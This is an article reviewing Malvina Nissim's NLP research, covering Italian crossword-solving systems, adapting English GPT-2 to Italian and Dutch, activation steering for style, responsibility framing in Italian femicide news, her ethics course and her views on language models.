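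Five teams took part. In one part of the task, systems were given a clue and the length of the answer and returned a ranked list of candidates. The organisers' baseline found the most similar clues in the training data and copied their answers. It put the right answer first 40% of the time, so much of crossword solving is recalling old clues. The best system reached 69%. It also looked up similar clues, but then used a large language model, GLM 4.6, to propose and rank answers.

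The other part was filling whole grids, from 5×5 to 13×13 squares. The best team, from the University of Bari, got 92% of letters and 85% of words right but solved only 34% of the 50 grids, since a single wrong letter meant a grid was not solved. The success rate fell quickly for grids larger than 5×5. The team's system for single clues had ranked the right answer first at most 58% of the time. In the grids, it could also use crossing letters by searching through combinations of likely answers and backtracking when they clashed.

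Most systems at EVALITA 2026 used smaller models that analyse text rather than generate it. Cutugno and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks were too hard for a large language model without further work. This evidence is weak, because small models are also cheaper to train and run. The system with the large model won on crossword clues by ten percentage points, though it also needed more than a simple prompt.

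### Recycling English GPT-2

The winning crossword grids came from a fine-tuned version of IT5, a model for understanding and generating Italian that Sarti and Nissim had released in 2022. Nissim had earlier worked with Wietse de Vries and others at Groningen on BERTje (2019), a Dutch version of Google's BERT. She had also worked with Lorenzo De Mattei, Michele Cafagna, Dell'Orletta and Marco Guerini on GePpeTto (2020), an Italian version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator.

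Training a language model from scratch takes more text and computing power than is available for many languages. In *As Good as New*, de Vries and Nissim (2020) tried to reuse the English GPT-2 instead. GPT-2 consists mainly of a table with an embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word) and a stack of layers that combines the embeddings in context to predict the next token. The table is specific to English, but some of what the layers do might apply to other languages.

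They started by giving the smallest GPT-2 a new vocabulary of Italian or Dutch tokens, each with a random embedding. Then they trained the model to predict the next token in about 13 gigabytes of text, changing only the embeddings. If they had trained the layers at the same time, the random embeddings would have caused large corrections throughout the model and could have destroyed what the layers had learned from English.

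Because the layers still worked as they did for English, each new word needed numbers that those layers could use, so words ended up near their translations even though training used no dictionary. The nearest neighbours of "while" were *mentre* in Italian and *terwijl* in Dutch. In a manual check of 200 tokens, 85% of the Italian matches and 89% of the Dutch ones were correct.

The model also learned some grammar this way. It put Italian adjectives after nouns and used an article before a possessive, as in *il suo nome* (literally "the his name"), neither of which is normal in English. But it sometimes wrote *di la* for *della* ("of the"), and it used English word order in Dutch sentences where the verb should come last.

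Next they moved to a larger GPT-2. Training a new table directly in this model gave poor results. But both sizes of GPT-2 have the same 50,000 or so English tokens, so de Vries and Nissim could calculate how to convert one table into the other. They looked for the matrix W that makes

Σ ‖W · small embedding − medium embedding‖²

as small as possible over all the English tokens, and then applied W to the Italian and Dutch embeddings. The converted table was only a starting point, and it needed more training.

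The last step was to unfreeze the layers and train the whole model gently to learn the remaining differences in word order. De Vries and Nissim did this for the small model. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. A perplexity of 40 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

| Perplexity (2020) | Italian | Dutch |
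|---|---|---|
| Small, new embeddings only | 44.2 | 48.9 |
| Small, new embeddings, then all layers | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| Medium, converted embeddings | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| Small, all layers from the start, same training time | 193.2 | 219.3 |
| GePpeTto, from scratch | 106.8 | – |

The order of training mattered, since training all layers from the start for the same amount of time gave a perplexity more than four times as high.

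De Vries and Nissim also asked 24 Italian and 15 Dutch speakers whether individual sentences could have been written by a person. In Italian, only the small model with all layers trained produced sentences that did not score significantly below human ones. Its perplexity was much lower than that of GePpeTto, which was trained from scratch, but its sentences were not rated significantly better, so perplexity overstated its advantage. In Dutch, the small model with all layers trained clearly beat the other two recycled models but still scored below human text.

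The method needs less computation than full training because it takes fewer passes over the data and converts embeddings for larger models. Each pass still takes nearly as much computation as in full training, since the computer has to trace errors back through every layer even when only the embedding table changes. De Vries and Nissim published the models and short instructions for applying the method to other languages. With Martijn Wieling, they later produced DUMB (2023), a benchmark for Dutch models.

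### Style transfer and steering

Nissim also worked with Huiyuan Lai and Antonio Toral on style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, for example by making an informal message formal. Pairs of sentences that differ only in style are scarce, and in 2021 the three published a method that does not need such pairs for the specific task. In 2022, they and Jiali Mao checked automatic scores for formality against human judgements. Nissim also lists a 2023 system for making medical language easier for patients and a study from the same year that applied style transfer to Italian news about femicide.

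Her more recent work on style changes a model's output without retraining it. In activation steering, a researcher runs a model on texts with and without some property, such as being in Italian, and compares the model's internal numbers. The difference gives a direction, v. While the model generates new text, the researcher adds that direction to its internal numbers, h:

new h = h + αv

The value of α sets the steering strength. If it is too low, it has little effect, and if it is too high, the text becomes less fluent. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) found in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* that the best value depends on the property, and proposed a way to adjust it during generation.

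In another 2024 study, *A Gentle Push Funziona Benissimo*, Scalena, Fersini and Nissim steered models towards Italian. The steered models did as well as models with extra training on Italian, or better. But the researchers also point out that newer models already did well in Italian without steering or extra training, which limits the possible gains.

A translator's style is a more difficult target because it is hard to describe in an instruction. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had models imitate particular literary translators from a few examples of their work. They first tested whether this was possible and examined how the models represented style internally. They then compared several prompting methods with several kinds of steering.

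Their main steering method used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features active for different translations, picked out those linked to a translator's style, and strengthened them. This reproduced the style reliably and kept the quality of the translation, while using less computation than prompting when the model was running. Prompting and steering had similar effects on the layers where the model represented style. Scalena and colleagues suggest that the two may work through a similar mechanism, although the similar effects do not prove it.

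## Blame in news reports, ethics teaching and public views

Nissim has also studied responsibility framing, which is how the wording of a report makes a person seem more or less to blame for an event. A newspaper can report the same killing as "she died", "she was murdered" or "he murdered her". The first doesn't mention a crime, the second can leave out the killer, and the third has to include him. Linguists had already found in smaller studies of Italian that a perpetrator seems less responsible when the wording makes him less prominent. In *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) tested this with sentences from real newspapers and then trained models to predict how readers would rate them.

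### How readers rated the sentences

The sentences came from 2,734 Italian news articles about femicides, killings of women because of their gender. One program labelled the type of event in each sentence, such as a killing, a death or a catastrophe, and another identified the grammar. Minnema and colleagues then sampled equally from each combination of event type and grammar, so that rare wordings would not be outnumbered by common ones. Markert and Nissim had recommended a similar approach after the metonymy task.

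They split responsibility into three questions: who or what the sentence focuses on, who or what it presents as the cause of the death, and who or what it presents as deserving blame. The answers can differ, as in "Blinded by jealousy, he killed her", which focuses on the man and presents him as the cause but arguably shifts some of the blame to jealousy. Readers scored the murderer, the victim, objects such as a gun, and emotions or other abstract concepts from 0 to 5, with slightly different options for each question.

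In total, 240 people rated 400 sentences. The raters were mainly students at Italian universities, and their average age was 23. Each answered one of the three questions for 50 sentences, so about ten people rated each sentence on each question.

The average blame score was 2.35 for the murderer, 1.36 for "no one", 0.82 for an abstract concept and 0.49 for the victim. Readers seldom thought that a sentence openly accused the woman, and more often thought that it accused nobody. The question was whom the sentence accuses, not whom the readers themselves held responsible, so the survey doesn't show that wording changes readers' own judgements.

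Minnema and colleagues broke the scores down by wording for focus, but not for blame:

| Wording | Focus on murderer (0–5) | Focus on victim (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, active ("he murdered her") | 3.90 | 2.66 |
| Killing, passive ("she was murdered") | 1.95 | 3.43 |
| Killing, noun ("the murder") | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Death, verb ("she died") | 1.87 | 3.92 |
| Death, noun ("her death") | 0.97 | 3.25 |
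| Catastrophe, noun ("the tragedy") | 1.32 | 2.71 |

The active wording, "he murdered her", put about twice as much focus on the murderer as the passive, "she was murdered". The passive hardly differed from "she died" in this respect, even though it names the crime. The press coverage that Nissim lists includes a *Corriere della Sera* headline calling the difference between *morta* ("dead") and *uccisa* ("killed") enormous, which does not match the results for focus on the murderer.

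Some of that difference may come from content rather than grammar. These were real sentences, and a reporter can only write "he murdered her" when there is a known killer or at least a suspect, so such sentences probably contain more information about the man. An earlier survey by co-author Chiara Zanchi and other linguists used invented reports, which make it easier to keep the facts constant. It also found that grammar affected how responsible the perpetrator seemed, so grammar probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

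### Predicting the ratings

Some people use the ends of a rating scale and others stay near the middle. To allow for this, Minnema and colleagues converted each score to

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

and averaged the results for each sentence. They trained models on three quarters of the sentences and tested them on the rest. Their main measure was

R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

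which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

The best model, a compact Italian version of BERT called BERTino, had an R² of 0.45 overall. It reached 0.61 for blame on the murderer but only 0.24 for blame on the victim. One likely reason is that few sentences in the survey accused the victim, so the model had little to learn from. A tool for editors based on this model would therefore be better at measuring blame on the killer than at detecting blame on the woman, although victim-blaming was a major reason for the research.

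A much simpler model that only counted words reached 0.49 for blame on the murderer. Words such as *uccide* ("kills") and *moglie* ("wife") raised its prediction, and *accaduto* ("happened") lowered it. Replacing the words with labels for events and roles from linguistic theory gave about the same overall result. Grammar may still matter, because Italian word forms already carry some of it, since *uccide* is active and *uccisa* usually belongs to a passive.

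*Dead or Murdered?* won a best-paper award. The five researchers advise against using the models on other kinds of violence and note that their results apply to young Italians at university. In *Responsibility Framing under the Magnifying Lens of NLP*, Minnema, Ruggiero and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to Dutch and Flemish reports of traffic crashes. Reporters face the same choice there, since they can write that a cyclist hit a car door or that a driver opened the door into the cyclist.

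### Rewriting the sentences

*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) treated changing how a sentence distributes blame as a form of style transfer. The program had to make the perpetrator seem more responsible without changing the facts, for example by rewriting "Woman murdered by husband" as "Man murders wife".

Few pairs of sentences differ only in the level of blame. The researchers matched low-blame and high-blame sentences about the same killing, but these often contained different details. So they trained two copies of mBART, a multilingual text model, on unpaired sentences. They trained one copy to raise the level of blame and the other to lower it, using each copy's output as training material for the other. They also gave some versions facts about the case, such as the names, the weapon and the relationship between killer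 and victim.

They also gave instructions to a 2022 version of GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. They found the instructions that worked best partly by accident. When they asked GPT-3 to explain how the low-blame and high-blame sentences differed, it produced a usable definition of the task, which they adapted into a prompt and then used to generate better example pairs.

Four people rated rewrites of 50 sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. Three people separately rated the example pairs that the researchers had selected for the best GPT-3 prompt.

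| Method | Blame on perpetrator | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| mBART | 2.14 | 7.72 |
| mBART, with case facts placed first | 4.50 | 3.62 |
| GPT-3, ten pairs from the news data | 2.08 | 8.17 |
| GPT-3, best prompt | 3.57 | 7.97 |
| Selected examples | 5.20 | 6.93 |

Methods that kept the content tended to score low on blame. The mBART version with the highest blame score often produced what was practically a different sentence. Even the examples the researchers had picked themselves scored only slightly above the middle of the scale.

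The raters came from the researchers' own circle, and Minnema and colleagues call the study a pilot. The raters also didn't score the original sentences, so the evidence that blame increased comes from the 2022 prediction model. It scored the originals 0.51 standard deviations below average on blame and the best GPT-3 rewrites 0.11 above.

A more serious problem is that a sentence may not contain the facts needed to assign blame. One original sentence was a question about how people were supposed to feel "when there have been two deaths". GPT-3 added that a man had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner, but he had actually killed his former partner and then himself. In another rewrite, a partner who "is suspected" became "the principal suspect", a stronger claim about the investigation.

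Newer models write far better than these, but a rewriting tool would still need a reliable source for facts that the original text leaves out. Minnema and colleagues see their systems as ways to study wording and suggest alternatives. They oppose using the systems to tell journalists how to write, and they believe authors remain responsible for their texts.

### The ethics course

Nissim also teaches future developers to think about problems like these in her course Ethical Aspects in Natural Language Processing, which began in 2021–22 for final-year bachelor's students in information science at Groningen. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes the course's six weeks of lectures and seminars, which move from general questions about AI to bias, misuse, data and how researchers report results.

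In one lecture, a student types up the class discussion as it happens. The class then considers whether the transcript counts as data, who owns it, and whether the typist's spelling and exclamation marks were neutral choices. In another exercise, students label the emotions in texts and find out how far they agree, much as Nissim and Markert did with metonymies. They also check the ethics statements in published papers against the field's checklist, and explain a disputed AI story to non-experts.

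Some of the material comes from outside academia. Students watch a Netflix series on swear words before discussing what happens when developers filter slurs out of training data. The filter may also remove writing by people who have reclaimed those words.

The final project has changed several times. In the first year, students interviewed senior researchers, mostly from the ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Nissim served on the committee herself until 2024. According to ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022), the association appointed the committee's nine original members in October 2021.

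After the release of ChatGPT, the students gave presentations in secondary schools around Groningen. In 2024–25 they made materials for others to reuse, including card games, a Dutch picture book about a girl with a chatbot on her tablet, and a website where visitors build an imaginary chatbot on a limited budget. Teenagers played one of the card games at a public event in Groningen in September 2025.

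Nissim also brought the course to Italy in 2023–24 and 2024–25. At Pavia it ran for 36 hours over six days. At Turin it was part of a broader course, with two three-hour classes a week for six weeks. The Italian master's students had less technical training, so they needed more explanation of how language models work. In the first year there was no time for school visits, so the students gave their presentations in class.

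Nissim and colleagues consider the course a great success, based on the students' projects and comments. One student told Nissim that preparing the school presentation had taught them more than three years of the degree. The three also cite psychology experiments in which people learned more when they prepared to teach a subject than when they only studied it. These experiments support the general method, but nobody has compared students on this course with a similar group taught differently, or measured what the school pupils learned. The evidence shows that some students were enthusiastic and produced inventive work, but not that they will make better decisions as developers.

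Nissim had worked with schools before the course began. From 2019 she coordinated the Italian computational linguistics association's workshops for young people, and Ludovica Pannitto did much of the work. In 2022 the two published an Italian introduction to the field, *Che cos'è la linguistica computazionale*.

### Public views, 2017–2025

In a TEDx talk in May 2017, Nissim argued that machines could help people think beyond stereotypes. Her example was author profiling, where people and programs use different clues to identify a writer's gender, and the programs' clues can be surprising. In a March 2021 talk to the European Council for International Women's Day, she discussed how far developers can remove human prejudice from AI.

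These positions are compatible because the systems learn different things. Researchers train a profiling program on texts by authors whose gender they know, so the data can contradict a stereotype. A program that learns to write like the people in its training data isn't corrected in this way and will tend to pick up their stereotypes too.

Nissim described this second problem to te Winkel in November 2022, shortly before her inaugural lecture at Groningen and nine days before the release of ChatGPT. When she asked Google Translate for the Italian for "I am a professor", it gave the masculine form. When she asked an image generator for a professor of computational linguistics with long, brown, curly hair, it produced nine white men with hair like that. She didn't think it made sense to blame the technology alone, since programs learn from what people write and post online.

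She said that developers can reduce such prejudice, but that they first have to decide what counts as one. Gender is a fairly clear case, while others are much subtler. A purely technical method can't decide what to correct. Nissim also said that she didn't want people to fear technology, only to remain critical and involved in how they use it.

ChatGPT soon made the subject more pressing. In 2023 Caselli, Lieto, Nissim and Viviana Patti explained the system to Italian readers in *Sono solo parole* ("They are just words"). They described ChatGPT as a product of known methods and warned readers not to treat it as a database, a search engine or an objective source. It could invent convincing facts and references, they wrote, because it worked with probabilities and had no formal notion of truth.

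Some of this is out of date. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web. The four authors also pointed to failures in elementary logic. Newer systems can use tools and work through a problem before answering, and developers also train them on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematical proofs and working code.

Caselli and colleagues also argued that these systems imitate human output by completely different mechanisms, so researchers should not explain their behaviour with theories of the human mind. They concluded from this that some apocalyptic warnings about AI were forced. But a system that doesn't reason as people do can still cause serious harm, including the mass disinformation and coordinated abuse that they themselves list as dangers.

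They were also concerned about jobs, bias, energy use and the workers who filter toxic material, some for less than $2 an hour. They thought that training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests had mostly superficial effects, because users could easily get around the restrictions. The training also raised questions about censorship and who decides which content to remove.

They recommended continuous public education about the technology and wanted national and international institutions to exercise control and intervene, particularly to preserve public, open research. They also asked for open data, reproducible experiments and shared computing facilities, but didn't propose specific rules for companies.

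In January 2025, Nissim returned to several of these subjects on the University of Groningen's *In Science Podcast*. She and hosts Tina Kretschmer and Wim Brons discussed what language models can and cannot do, their biases, and their effects on education and society.

### The 2026 essay

By then Nissim was also asking what kind of language these models produce. She had raised the question in keynotes in Bolzano in late 2024 and Utrecht in early 2025, and developed it further during a two-month stay in Edinburgh. The resulting essay, *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026), appeared at the Italian association's conference in Palermo that September.

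Nissim's main argument is that researchers are using the same models for two incompatible purposes. To study a language, they need models that learn from it as people use it, with as little filtering as possible, but to build a useful and safe product, they have to select the data and change the model's behaviour. She thinks combining these purposes has produced systems that write "nobody's language".

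Nissim makes the case with seven Italian models from 2020 to 2024, in a section called "Italian Models My Ass!" Several began as models trained mainly on English. Their developers then taught them to follow instructions in Italian using Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated from English. People wrote only 175 of the original examples, and a language model generated the rest. Nissim says most of the translations are usable, but some exercises no longer make sense, such as an anagram that only works in English.

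Translation can also give away the answer to a test question. The answer to the English question "What is your hallux?" is "big toe", but Italian uses *alluce* for both terms. The translated question is *Qual è il tuo alluce?* and the expected answer is *alluce*, so a model can get it right without knowing anything about anatomy.

The last stage is alignment, which here means further training to make a model helpful and keep it from producing harmful or biased answers. Nissim thinks some of the outrage about biased models is sensationalistic, but that the concern about safety is justified because so many people use them. In her view, bias is too deeply embedded for developers to remove, so alignment can only constrain what a model produces. She also welcomes research on alignment that allows for different users and values. But each intervention takes the model further from natural language,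 and someone has to decide what behaviour is desirable, a point she had made about prejudice in 2022.

She therefore suggests two lines of work. One would build smaller, mostly unaltered models for research on language and culture, without expecting the public to use them. The other would build heavily controlled assistants that write in recognisably artificial language. She compares personal writing to haute couture and machine text to ready-to-wear clothes. She used ChatGPT to rephrase some of the essay's sentences when she didn't much care about their style.

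Nissim describes the proposal as "not something I am fully convinced about", and her own published experiments give good reasons for doubt. She and Wietse de Vries showed that a model adapted from the English GPT-2 can still write natural Italian sentences. However, that model learned from ordinary Italian text, so the result doesn't weaken her criticism of translated training data.

The call for artificial-sounding assistants is harder to reconcile with her other work. Steering a model towards a literary translator's style, for example, is useful because some readers want a machine's text to resemble a particular person's. People who use AI to write letters or speeches may want the same. Nissim cites research showing that users often choose models for their style, but she takes this as evidence that there could be many varieties of artificial language.

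Her examples also leave out the commercial chatbots of 2026. She accepts that newer systems have more elaborate training and can use tools, but argues that their behaviour still depends on the language they learned from. That may well be true, but mistakes in a 2023 set of translated instructions are weak evidence about the Italian that leading systems now produce.
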